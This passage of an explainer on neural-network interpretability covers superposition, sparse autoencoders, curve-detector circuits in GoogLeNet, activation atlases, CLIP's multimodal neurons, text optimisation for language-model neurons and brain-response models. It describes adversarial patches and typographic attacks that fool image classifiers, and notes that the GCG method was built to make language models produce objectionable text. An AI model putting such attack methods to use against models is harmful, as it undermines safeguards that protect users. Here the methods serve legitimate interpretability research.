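|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat leg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Curve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Petal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Much like channel 55, neuron 1 responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, so a picture of it would mix all three. A neuron in the next layer can still detect cat faces by computing max(a₁ + a₂ − 1, 0), which is 1 for a cat face and 0 for each of the other five features. The scheme fails if a car front and a curve appear together, because all four neurons then have an activation of 1 and the next layer would detect all six features. Superposition therefore works best if features are sparse, meaning that few appear at once.

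Polysemantic neurons have been observed, and superposition is a hypothesis about their cause. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives other possible causes. A layer might represent fewer features than it has neurons, but along directions that don't line up with the neurons, so that a simple rotation would recover the features. It might also represent some features non-linearly, or memorise inputs without using anything like a feature. The post still describes superposition as the probable cause of a substantial share of cases.

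Directions may also be the wrong thing to visualise. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling all the activations in a layer, which leaves their direction unchanged, can switch neurons in later layers on or off. The same direction can therefore have different effects on the rest of the network.

### Learning the directions

If features are sparse, a program can try to find their directions from a layer's activations alone, without labels. A sparse autoencoder does this by approximating the activations a as

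a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a learned direction and each f measures how active the corresponding feature is for the current input. The autoencoder's encoder computes the f values from a. Training reduces the sum of the approximation error and a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …), where λ sets the penalty's strength.

The penalty favours descriptions that use few features. In the example above, a cat face gives the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). If every direction has length 1, describing this point with neurons 1 and 2 takes two values of 1, a total of 2. A single direction halfway between those two neurons describes it with one value of √2, or about 1.41. If cat faces are common in the training data, the autoencoder can therefore lower the penalty by learning a direction for them.

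The objective is the same as for a single neuron, except that f replaces the neuron's activation. The encoder acts as one more layer on top of the network, and backpropagation runs through it to the pixels. *ADAPT* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, states the aim as finding the input x that maximises f(x). Erhan and colleagues wrote the same expression for a hidden unit in 2009, but they also constrained the norm of the image.

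### The missing curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of GoogLeNet, using activations from ten positions in each training image. The autoencoders had between two and eight times as many features as inputs. Gorton made pictures of the features with the 2017 method and checked them against dataset examples at ten levels of activation, not just the strongest.

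Some of the features were clearer than the neurons that contributed to them. In the second convolutional layer, for example, a feature that detected gradual changes in brightness drew mostly on channel 44, which earlier researchers had been unable to classify. The autoencoder split that channel into features for brightness, colour contrast and fine stripes. In module 3b, one channel detected boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

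The most convincing result concerns curves, because the test doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a picture. Researchers had already found channels in module 3b that each detect curves at a different orientation, but some orientations were missing. Gorton drew artificial curves at many orientations and sizes and measured how strongly each feature responded. Some features closely matched the known channels, and others detected curves at several of the missing orientations.

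Another channel in the module responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into one detector for each orientation and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an artefact of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, as expected if it were an artefact. But this also means that the features a researcher finds depend partly on λ, the chosen strength of the penalty.

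Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't claim a systematic comparison. For modules 3a and 3b, the autoencoders covered only the channels with one filter size. Later experiments showed that many features are spread over channels with different filter sizes, so the autoencoders probably missed some features.

### Are the pictures clearer?

A better unit than the neuron doesn't guarantee a more readable picture. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied modules 4a to 4e with autoencoders that keep only the 32 most active features for each input. Some features detected animals facing left or right, and others detected particular kinds of dog. Yet their optimised pictures tended to be "very abstract", and Bozoukov needed dataset examples to interpret them, though the pictures and examples agreed "more often than not".

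Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, got a clearer picture from ResNet-18. Starting from noise, the search for one feature produced circular shapes and then something with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Flovik also weakened the connections that carried a "church" feature, which reduced the network's accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes. This is good evidence that the feature affects the network's output, but the task had only ten classes and the autoencoder worked on the layer just before the class scores. A feature there can be almost the same as an output neuron, so the golf ball image is weak evidence about inner layers.

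*PURE* (2024) offers an alternative to sparse autoencoders for dealing with unclear neurons. It splits polysemantic neurons by identifying which parts of the network are relevant to them on different inputs. This separated the neurons' meanings better than activation-based methods did, as measured by a score based on CLIP.

According to *Concept-SAE* (2025), researchers typically study these features in image networks by looking at images that strongly activate them and at maps of where they are active. Most studies don't use optimised pictures of the features. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tests features from several kinds of network on practical tasks and reports that the features are interpretable.

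Such maps can mislead, however, because a transformer mixes information from the whole image, so the patch where a feature is most active may not be what activates it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature in CLIP that seemed to detect an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose, as in a roaring face. Han and colleagues traced each activation back to the patches that caused it. When inserted, these patches restored or suppressed the activation more effectively than the most active patches did.

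## From pictures of neurons to explanations of a network

A picture of a channel can serve as a name for the number the channel computes. Researchers who have the picture can count how often the channel responds across a set of photographs, look for a matching channel in another network, and trace its effect on the class scores. They can also predict what a change to the image or the weights will do, then test the prediction. A DeepDream image can't be used in these ways because it is produced from a whole layer and doesn't identify any channel in it.

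### The 2017 catalogue

The Inception modules pictured in the appendix to *Feature Visualization* output 5,488 channels in total, based on the sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list. Google's blog post announcing *Feature Visualization* sorted a selection of the pictures into edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects, and described each kind as built from the one before.

The pictures support the order from edges to objects, since edges appear in early layers and objects in late ones. They can't show that the network computes textures from edges, because each picture shows what excites one channel and leaves out the earlier channels that feed into it. The post also includes blends of two channels, such as a series of images from artistic patterns to lizard eyes. A blend shows what would excite both channels, but the network may never combine them.

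In the March 2018 post that introduced Lucid, Google acknowledged that the 2017 pictures left out how neurons "connect to what the network does in practice". Lucid came with notebooks that reproduced the pictures at the click of a button and an article about that connection.

### From a floppy ear to a breed of dog

That article, Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, joined pictures of neurons to attribution. One of its examples is a photograph of a Labrador retriever, which the program analyses as follows:

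1. It runs the photograph through GoogLeNet as far as a middle layer, such as module 4d, and records the activations.
2. It shows each active channel as a picture instead of a number and sorts the pictures by activation. Some look like a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur.
3. It uses backpropagation to find how fast each class score would rise if a channel's activation rose.
4. It multiplies this rate by the activation to estimate how much the channel contributed to each class.
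5. It draws a heatmap of where in the photograph the channel responded.

If a is a neuron's activation and s[k] the score for class k, the estimate in step 4 is

contribution to class k ≈ a · ∂s[k]/∂a

Suppose the floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 4 at one position, and the rate is 0.3 for "Labrador retriever", 0.25 for "beagle" and −0.1 for a breed with upright ears. The neuron then adds 1.2 to the Labrador score and 1.0 to the beagle score, and subtracts 0.4 from the third. Because softmax uses exponentials, adding 1.2 makes "Labrador retriever" about 3.3 times as probable relative to any class whose score stays the same. These numbers are invented, but Google reported that detecting a floppy ear did raise the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle".

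Attribution shows that a numbered channel added 1.2 to a score for this photograph, and the picture shows that the channel detects floppy ears. A researcher needs both to know that the network's floppy-ear detector contributed to this score.

The picture also shows more detail than a phrase would. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different ear lengths, degrees of droopiness and surroundings. Labelling them all "floppy ear" would hide these differences.

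The attribution is only an estimate, because it assumes that the score keeps changing at the current rate. Suppose a score rises by the same amount as a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays level. At an activation of 2 the rate is 0, so the estimated contribution is also 0, although switching the neuron off would lower the score by 1. Google considered attribution between neighbouring layers reliable, because the calculation between them is essentially linear. Over longer distances, its experience suggested that attribution to the output was more consistent from high-level features than from pixels.

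For heatmaps, Google also changed how max pooling passes the gradient back. The changed version splits the gradient among the neurons in proportion to their activations, instead of giving all of it to the most active one. In a window with activations of 3 and 1, the first neuron receives three quarters of the gradient and the second receives one quarter.

For a single photograph, module 4c produces 512 activations at each of 196 positions, too many for anyone to inspect. Google therefore used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates this 196 by 512 table as the product of two much smaller tables. If it combines the channels into six groups, for example, one table lists how strongly each group is present at each position, and the other lists how much each channel belongs to each group. Together they hold 4,248 numbers instead of 100,352. A viewer can then look at six pictures,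 one for each group, though the groups apply only to that photograph.

Google chose GoogLeNet for these demonstrations because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, but didn't know why. The floppy-ear example may therefore be easier to follow than a typical example from another network.

### What a million photographs have in common

To see what a layer represents across many images, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, visualised combinations of neurons that activate together. They compared single neurons to letters and common combinations to words.

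Carter and colleagues ran a million ImageNet training images through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations at one random position in each. At module 4c, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers. They used the UMAP algorithm to place the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists within each cell and optimised an image for each average. They used attribution to label each cell with the class it most supported.

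The optimisation needed a different objective. Let v be a cell's average and h the activations that an image produces. Maximising the dot product h · v can favour an image that excites only one of the channels in v. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v:

(h · v) · cos(h, v)ⁿ

Suppose v is (1, 1). An image with activations (4, 0) has a dot product of 4 with v, and one with activations (1.5, 1.5) has a dot product of 3. The dot product alone is higher for the first image, even though that image doesn't excite the second channel. With n = 1, the values become about 2.8 and 3, so the balanced image scores higher.

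Module 4c is also DeepDream's default layer. The atlas of this layer has animal heads in one corner, followed by fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and water. Text, people and fruit occupy other regions. DeepDream amplifies whichever of these patterns a photograph faintly contains, while the atlas shows them side by side and links them to classes.

Comparing layers suggests how some classes take shape. In module 4c, sand and water are separate and both support "sandbar", and by module 5b they have merged. In module 4d, the evidence for "fireboat" consists of windows, cranes and water, though the windows alone support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat".

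### Predicting a mistake with a baseball

Carter and colleagues also made atlases that compare two classes, placing the activations that favour each class on opposite sides. In the atlas for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one image on the shark side resembled the red stitching of a baseball. Attribution linked this activation to several kinds of ball, above all "baseball". The researchers guessed that the detector for stitching also responds to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

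If so, a baseball should make a grey whale look more like a great white shark to the classifier. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top class did change to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

The atlas for "snorkel" and "scuba diver" suggested a similar mix-up, in which a detector for steam locomotives also responds to air tanks. In the atlas for "frying pan" and "wok", noodles counted towards "wok", and OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that noodles in the corner of a picture can fool the classifier. The noodle patch had a weaker effect than the other patches, which is consistent with the noodles' position nearer the middle of the atlas.

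To test more than a few chosen photographs, the researchers tried ten patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the classification to the intended class in about two in five images, or about one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and patch size for each image. They also tried patches of random noise to check that the effect didn't come merely from covering part of the original object.

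This is better evidence than a plausible picture, because the researchers used the atlas to predict an error and then produced it. It doesn't confirm their explanation, however, because the baseball may have affected the shark score through other channels, and the researchers never switched off the suspected detector. Carter and colleagues add that they tested only one network, that not every pair of classes suggests such a patch, and that patches made by optimisation are far more effective than these.

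An atlas also depends on the photographs in the sample and the settings of the mapping algorithm. Atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare because similar features can appear in different places.

### Ten channels that detect curves

Attribution relates a channel to the output, but it doesn't explain how the network computes the channel's activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues, by then at OpenAI, proposed to study this through circuits, which are sets of features and the weights that connect them. Their most thorough example is a family of ten channels in GoogLeNet's module 3b, each of which seems to detect curves at a different orientation. The channels respond most strongly to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels.

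In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) began with optimised pictures of the channels they studied. Every picture contained a curve, even with a diversity term. The pictures also unexpectedly contained short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers suggest several possible explanations, such as the spokes of wheels in the training photographs, but favour none.

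A picture shows only what excites a channel most. The channel could still respond weakly to something unrelated, so Cammarata and colleagues took channel 379 and studied its whole range of activations. Before the ReLU, its average value on ImageNet was about −200, and it was positive in only 11% of cases. They drew random samples of image patches at every level:

| Value before the ReLU | Typical image patches |
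|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the optimised picture |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, at a slightly wrong angle or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or patches without arcs |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation |

Many of the patches with the highest activations showed clocks, so the channel might have been a clock detector. Attribution helped to rule this out. Before its ReLU, the channel's value is a weighted sum of the activations in module 3a, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives its exact contribution. To explain the channel's response to a given photograph, Cammarata and colleagues optimised an image for the combination of 3a channels that had contributed most. The resulting images contained the curved outlines, which indicates that the channel was responding to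 the clock's edge.

### Labels, rotations and drawings

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing their activations, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves with an opposing orientation. The groups corresponded closely to different levels of activation, and the strongest activations came almost entirely from curves.

Strong activations are rare, however, so most patches that excite the channel do so only weakly, and many of those have no obvious curve. To judge how much these weak activations matter, the researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. An activation of 100 in 1% of cases contributes 1 to the channel's average, while an activation of 5 in 10% of cases contributes 0.5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the channel's output.

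That leaves 45% for everything else, which is a lot for a channel that supposedly detects only curves. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images. They have some evidence for this, because attribution revealed faint curves in many patches that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. After looking at hundreds of images, he had begun to see afterimages, which made faint curves hard to judge. The 55% is still a rough figure, because Cammarata did all the labelling himself and was an author of the study.

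Two further experiments didn't depend on his labels. In the first, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one of the ten channels. As that channel's activation fell, the channel for the next orientation became more active, so the channels appear to detect the same shape at different angles.

In the second, they drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changes of colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles excited the channels less than curves did, and mainly when one side of the angle lined up with the preferred curve. The response grew as the researchers rounded the corner. Barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that no optimised picture had revealed.

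### Reading the weights

These experiments establish what the channels respond to, and the weights show how the network produces those responses. Module 3a already contains simpler curve detectors. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each one to each curve detector in module 3b, with one weight for every relative position.

Olah and colleagues found that when the early and late detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve of that orientation. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The later channel therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of its preferred curve in the right places, and subtracts evidence for pieces that bend the other way.

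As a simplified example, suppose the curve passes through five positions in the grid. Each position has a weight of 1 for the matching early detector and −1 for the opposing one, and the neuron has a constant term of −2.

| Activations of the early detectors along the curve | Weighted sum | Activation after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Matching detector: 1 at all five positions | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Matching detector: 1 at two positions only | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
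| Both detectors: 0.4 at all five positions | 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| Opposing detector: 1 at all five positions | −5 − 2 = −7 | 0 |

The neuron responds to a complete curve but not to a short fragment, and an ambiguous line cancels itself out.

Pictures are essential to this reading because they identify the channels that the weights connect. Someone who knew only the channel numbers would see a curve of positive values in the grid but couldn't tell that the input channels also detected curves. The weights, in turn, help check the pictures, because their curved arrangement would be hard to explain if the early channels detected something else, such as fur.

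The grids simplify the real network. GoogLeNet first compresses the channels of module 3a with a 1 × 1 convolution and then applies the 5 × 5 filters. The researchers multiplied the two sets of weights, which ignores the ReLU between the two convolutions. They also left out many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand.

The weights leading out of module 3b fit the same interpretation. Channels in the next layer combine the curve detectors into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

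### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

If researchers understand an algorithm, they should be able to write it themselves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, without training, to detect curves in the way they had described. Its first filters detect edges, and later ones combine these into lines, short curves and then full curves.

The artificial detectors responded similarly to the originals on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations.

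The original circuit has around 50,000 weights, too many to copy by eye. Symmetry made the task manageable, because the weights for one orientation are roughly a rotated copy of those for another. A researcher who understands one detector therefore mostly understands the whole family.

The result shows that the described algorithm is enough to detect curves in simple drawings. The algorithm doesn't explain everything the original weights do, because the handmade detectors work less well on the colours and textures of real photographs. The comparison used drawings, which suit the handmade detectors.

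Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They argue that optimised pictures and dataset examples make the main function of most neuron families clear at a glance, and that they had understood the basics of the curve detectors this way from the start. Their first impression of the curve detectors was right, but they could only know this after months of checking.

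### Dogs, cars and a feature nobody expected

Olah and colleagues traced several more complex circuits. One spans four layers and has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later set of channels responds to heads facing either way. The weights also reflect anatomy, since a channel for a head with a neck responds to the head only when it is on the correct side.

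Another channel, in module 4c, detects cars. Its weights favour windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this feature over several channels that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, which makes those channels polysemantic.

Neither circuit has as much support as the curve detectors. For example, Olah and colleagues still planned to test their explanation of the dog heads by editing the weights.

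Pictures were particularly useful for finding features that nobody had thought to look for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of channels that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. These detectors were harder to predict than curve detectors, which neuroscientists had already found in animals, but they make sense as a way to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

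Researchers can also use such descriptions to compare networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and a residual network. They called this evidence anecdotal because they hadn't compared the networks systematically or shown that the weights also matched.

### Neurons in CLIP that respond to pictures and words

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) used optimised pictures and dataset examples to study the last convolutional layer of the image-processing part of four versions of CLIP.

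Many of the neurons responded to very different forms of the same subject. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the written word "spider". Others seemed to represent emotions, regions of the world or famous people. Some combined subjects in troubling ways; one, for example, linked terrorism with Islam.

A single picture is a poor guide to neurons like these. A viewer couldn't tell from a drawing of a spider that the written word has a similar effect, so the researchers needed many real images to find the range of things each neuron responded to. The neurons also didn't account for everything CLIP could do. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but Goh and colleagues couldn't find a neuron for the city.

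The discovery that written words excite the same neurons as objects led Goh and colleagues to test CLIP by writing "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat. CLIP then gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The technology news site The Decoder describes a variant in which several dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activated a finance neuron, and CLIP labelled the dog a piggy bank. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* traces this weakness to the high level of abstraction in CLIP's last layers.

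The test confirms that text can override the rest of an image, but it is less clear that CLIP made a mistake. It had to choose one label for a picture that contained both a meerkat and the word "iPod", and the options didn't include a caption such as "a meerkat with 'iPod' written on it".

The test also doesn't isolate the effect of a single neuron, since text on an image affects many at once. To show that a particular neuron matters, a researcher has to change its activation directly. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) did this in a different system, which uses a language model to describe images. Changing the activations of neurons associated with a concept could remove that concept from the caption.

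### Whether researchers still use optimised images

Researchers still optimise images for neurons in vision networks, but according to *Concept-SAE*, dataset examples are the usual way to interpret a sparse autoencoder's features. Much of the recent work on optimised images, such as Zhou and colleagues' diffusion method, aims to improve the optimisation itself.

Some circuit research no longer needs pictures to find the relevant parts of a network. Andrade (2025) looked for the connections in AlexNet that matter for recognising a category. The procedure scores each connection by its estimated contribution to the activation of the category's output neuron and removes those with the lowest scores. Pictures could still help to explain the remaining connections.

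Written descriptions don't always replace optimised images, either. Yamauchi and colleagues made their MACO images as a step towards a written explanation of why a network classified a photograph as it did. Their program runs each image through the network and converts the resulting activations into CLIP's format, using a mapping learned from 20% of ImageNet's training images. It then selects the closest of about 130 written descriptions.

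The program uses integrated gradients to find the six neurons that contributed most to the classification. This form of attribution averages the rate of change in the score as the activations grow from zero to their actual values, which corrects the kind of error that can affect the simpler estimate in the floppy-ear example. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as an activation grows from 0 to 1, then stops rising. If the activation is 2, the average rate is about 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct contribution of about 1. The simpler estimate gives 0.

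For one photograph of a cat, an earlier method that compared the whole photograph with text produced the explanation "cushions". The new method produced "whisker spots", which is a much more plausible reason for the classification.

No one has to look at the optimised image in this method, so it doesn't need to be readable to a person. But the explanation can only be one of the descriptions on the list. A language model writes 100 of them from the name of the class, and a model that processes both images and text writes another 30 from the photograph and the class name. If the network relied on a pattern that neither model described, the method would return the closest description on the list. Several floppy-ear detectors that respond most strongly to different images could easily get the same description.

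## The same method on language models and brains

The single-unit objective can also apply to units outside image classifiers. Optimising it requires a calculation that backpropagation can follow from the unit back to the input, and an input that a person can still read after it changes. In a language model, backpropagation works almost all the way back to the input, but a small change to text produces something that isn't text. With a brain, people can look at the optimised image as usual, but nobody can run backpropagation through a living cell.

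### Why text resists gradient ascent

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. BERT, a language model Google published in 2018, has 30,522 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. From the embeddings onwards, backpropagation works as it does in an image network, so a program can calculate how to change the 768 numbers to excite a neuron.

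However, the changed numbers usually don't correspond to any token. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) use colours to explain the problem. A pixel can go from green to red in small steps that are all valid colours, but nothing lies between the words "green" and "red".

They tried to get round this by giving BERT a mixture of tokens and gradually forcing the mixture to become a single token. The program keeps a score for every token and computes the weights of the mixture as

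weights = softmax(scores / T)

where T is called the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 10 gives them weights of about 0.52 and 0.48. At a temperature of 1 the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and at 0.1 the first token has practically all the weight. The program starts with a high temperature and lowers it during the search.

Each search began with one of the ten sentences in a large collection that activated the neuron most strongly. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, though the sentence quickly became gibberish. For other neurons, the program couldn't even get back to the starting activation. Allowing only one word to change helped, but the search still sometimes failed.

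Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely reasons. In one run, "hands" excited the neuron most but had a very low weight in the mixture. As the temperature fell, the program ruled it out and was left with three word pieces that hardly excited the neuron. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the most similar embeddings, so nothing nearby would lead gradient ascent towards "for".

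The same technique worked much better when used to find a sentence that reproduced the activations of a whole layer. It recovered sentences most completely from early layers. In some layers it replaced words with similar ones, such as "sites" with "venues". A whole layer's activations probably constrain the words far more than a single neuron's does.

### Inputs between the words

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that the result be a word. They optimised one unconstrained input for each of 924 BERT neurons and compared it with the real word that activated the neuron most. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best words.

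The optimised inputs also didn't closely resemble any word. Their cosine similarity to the nearest word averaged only 0.124, whereas "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word wasn't the one that excited the neuron most.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a single word captures only about 3% of what a neuron can do, so explanations based on words are doubtful. The first claim fairly describes their numbers, but the second doesn't necessarily follow from it. BERT never receives these in-between inputs when it processes text, so the high activations may be like the noise that unconstrained gradient ascent produces in images. The comparison also used single words, which would understate the response of a neuron that detects phrases.

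They had more success with groups of neurons. When they optimised an input for 250 to 450 neurons that a particular word excites, the result seemed close in meaning to real words.

### Swapping one token at a time

Later methods work with real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to decide which replacements to try. They build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to make language models produce objectionable text. If g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at one position, e the current token's embedding and e′ that of a possible replacement, the estimated effect of the swap is

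change in activation ≈ (e′ − e) · g

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with g = (2, −1), e = (0.5, 0.5) and e′ = (1, 0). The estimate is 0.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1.5. One backward pass gives such an estimate for every token at every position. The estimates are accurate only for small changes, and a swap is a large one, so the program runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps and keeps the best.

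GCG usually produces gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore added a penalty for improbable text, which does much the same job as an image prior. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

f(t) − λ · H(t)

where f(t) is the neuron's activation for the text t. H(t), the cross-entropy, measures how improbable a language model finds the text, averaged over its tokens. Because the best value of λ differs between neurons, EPO optimises eight texts at once with values from 0.1 to 10. The researcher gets a range of results, from fairly natural text to gibberish that excites the neuron more.

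Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10 of the language model Pythia-12B. The table shows four of the results, each 12 tokens long. Ordinary passages of that length have an average cross-entropy of 3.7.

| Optimised text | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "Select Correspond with Source (For exampl," | 8.06 | 6.85 |
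| "arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 |

The neuron evidently responds to phrases that introduce an example. It also responds to "i.e.", to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to the misspelling "exmaple", which a search through real text would rarely find. But this description holds only for activations above 5, since many unrelated texts produce weaker ones. The search was also unreliable, and the highest activation it found varied from 2.4 to 10.2 between runs. For a neuron in layer 3, even the texts that activated it most had no clear theme.

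### Does the text need to be fluent?

More recent work applies these methods to the features of sparse autoencoders. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested 205 features from two language models. They added a step to EPO in which a second language model rewrites many of the tokens but keeps those that activate the feature most. This version produced a higher activation than the best dataset example for 96.9% of the features.

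The optimised texts sometimes corrected a misleading description. One feature responded mostly to the number "1", which its published description didn't make clear. Given that description and the dataset examples, GPT-4o wrote texts that excited the feature only weakly, while EPO found texts that excited it more strongly.

Graham and colleagues counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, the range they observed in human writing. The upper limit is generous, since Thompson and colleagues considered only values below about 6 normal for their short texts. Under this rule, standard EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of the features, largely because most of GCG's texts were too improbable to qualify.

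*ADAPT* instead compared raw activations on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, and GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of them. The paper's own method starts with likely continuations of many short texts, then alternates between using the gradient and using the language model to propose swaps. This method beat GCG on 70.4% of the features and EPO on 78.6%.

Three raters, one of them an author, also judged how clearly the texts showed what 60 of the features detect. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to their ratings. Texts with higher activations tended to get better ratings, with a correlation of 0.645 for plain GCG. So a person can often spot the pattern in gibberish if the search has found it. But the raters were given an explanation and dataset examples, and the pattern would be much harder to recognise for a feature nobody has explained.

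### Why researchers use dataset examples instead

To find dataset examples, a program runs a language model over a large body of text once and records which passages activate each unit most. This takes the same time for one unit as for thousands. EPO needs a separate search for each unit, which took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor in Thompson and colleagues' experiments. At that rate, 10,000 neurons would take 23 days, and one search per neuron is often not enough.

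Dataset examples are also readable from the start, and optimisation may offer little advantage over them when the text must be readable. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and compared EPO with a search through 100 million tokens. EPO produced higher activations when any text was allowed, but with a cross-entropy limit of 6, the search through real text did slightly better.

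The choice between dataset examples and optimisation is therefore mostly practical. Dataset examples can mislead too. Baeumel and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which BERT neurons seemed to represent one concept in one dataset and an unrelated concept in another. Optimisation is more attractive for studying a few units of special interest, or a combination of units that wasn't in the original search.

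### A network that stands in for the brain

Electrodes and scanners can measure how strongly part of a brain responds to an image, but they can't supply a gradient. One solution is to use an evolutionary algorithm, which doesn't need one. The algorithm makes variations of an image, researchers show them to an animal, and the algorithm keeps those that get the strongest response, but this takes very many measurements.

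The alternative is to build a model of the response and run gradient ascent on the model:

1. Researchers show an animal or a person many images or film clips and record the responses.
2. They run the same material through a trained image network and fit weights that predict the responses from its activations.
3. They optimise an image for the predicted response.
4. They show this image to the animal or person and measure the real response.

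In the simplest case, the prediction is a weighted sum of activations, like the objective for a direction in activation space, except that brain recordings determine the weights.

The last step is essential because gradient ascent raises only the model's prediction. The model was fitted to ordinary images, and the search can lead to images so unusual that the prediction is no longer accurate.

### Images shown to monkeys and people

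Two 2019 experiments established this line of work. Walker and colleagues used deep predictive models to find what most excites neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo studied V4, an area of the macaque's visual cortex that responds to features such as curves and fragments of shapes. They based their predictions on a single layer of a network, and the images they generated drove the electrical responses they recorded in V4.

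Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, extended the approach to people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains a great many neurons, so a picture for one voxel isn't comparable to a picture of one neuron.

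Their model used about 78,000 activations from 21 layers of Inception V3. They fitted it to brain recordings of people watching two hours of film clips. They then subtracted the average weights of all voxels from those of the chosen voxel, and optimised images for 2,500 steps in Fourier coordinates. Because of the subtraction, the images emphasise what distinguishes the chosen voxel from the others and leave out much of what activates all of them.

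Images for voxels in V2, an early visual area, had high-contrast patches in the expected part of the visual field. Images for voxels in face areas contained eyes and mouths, and those for a scene area contained elements of buildings and streets. Images for one group of voxels outside the established areas contained shapes like upright bodies, which may point to an undescribed area. Shinkle and Lescroart checked the single-voxel images only by eye and didn't show them to anyone in a scanner.

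The researchers did test images made for five whole regions of the brain. In both participants, four of the five regions responded more strongly to their own images than to images made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one participant and only in the face area for the other. The researchers then made images from the averaged predictions for four people and showed these images to four other people. The difference was significant in three regions, including the face area, so the images didn't depend on features peculiar to one person's brain.

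These scans are good evidence that the images preferentially excite their target regions. They don't show whether the images excite a region more than a good photograph would, because the comparison was with other optimised images.

### The face area in TRIBE v2

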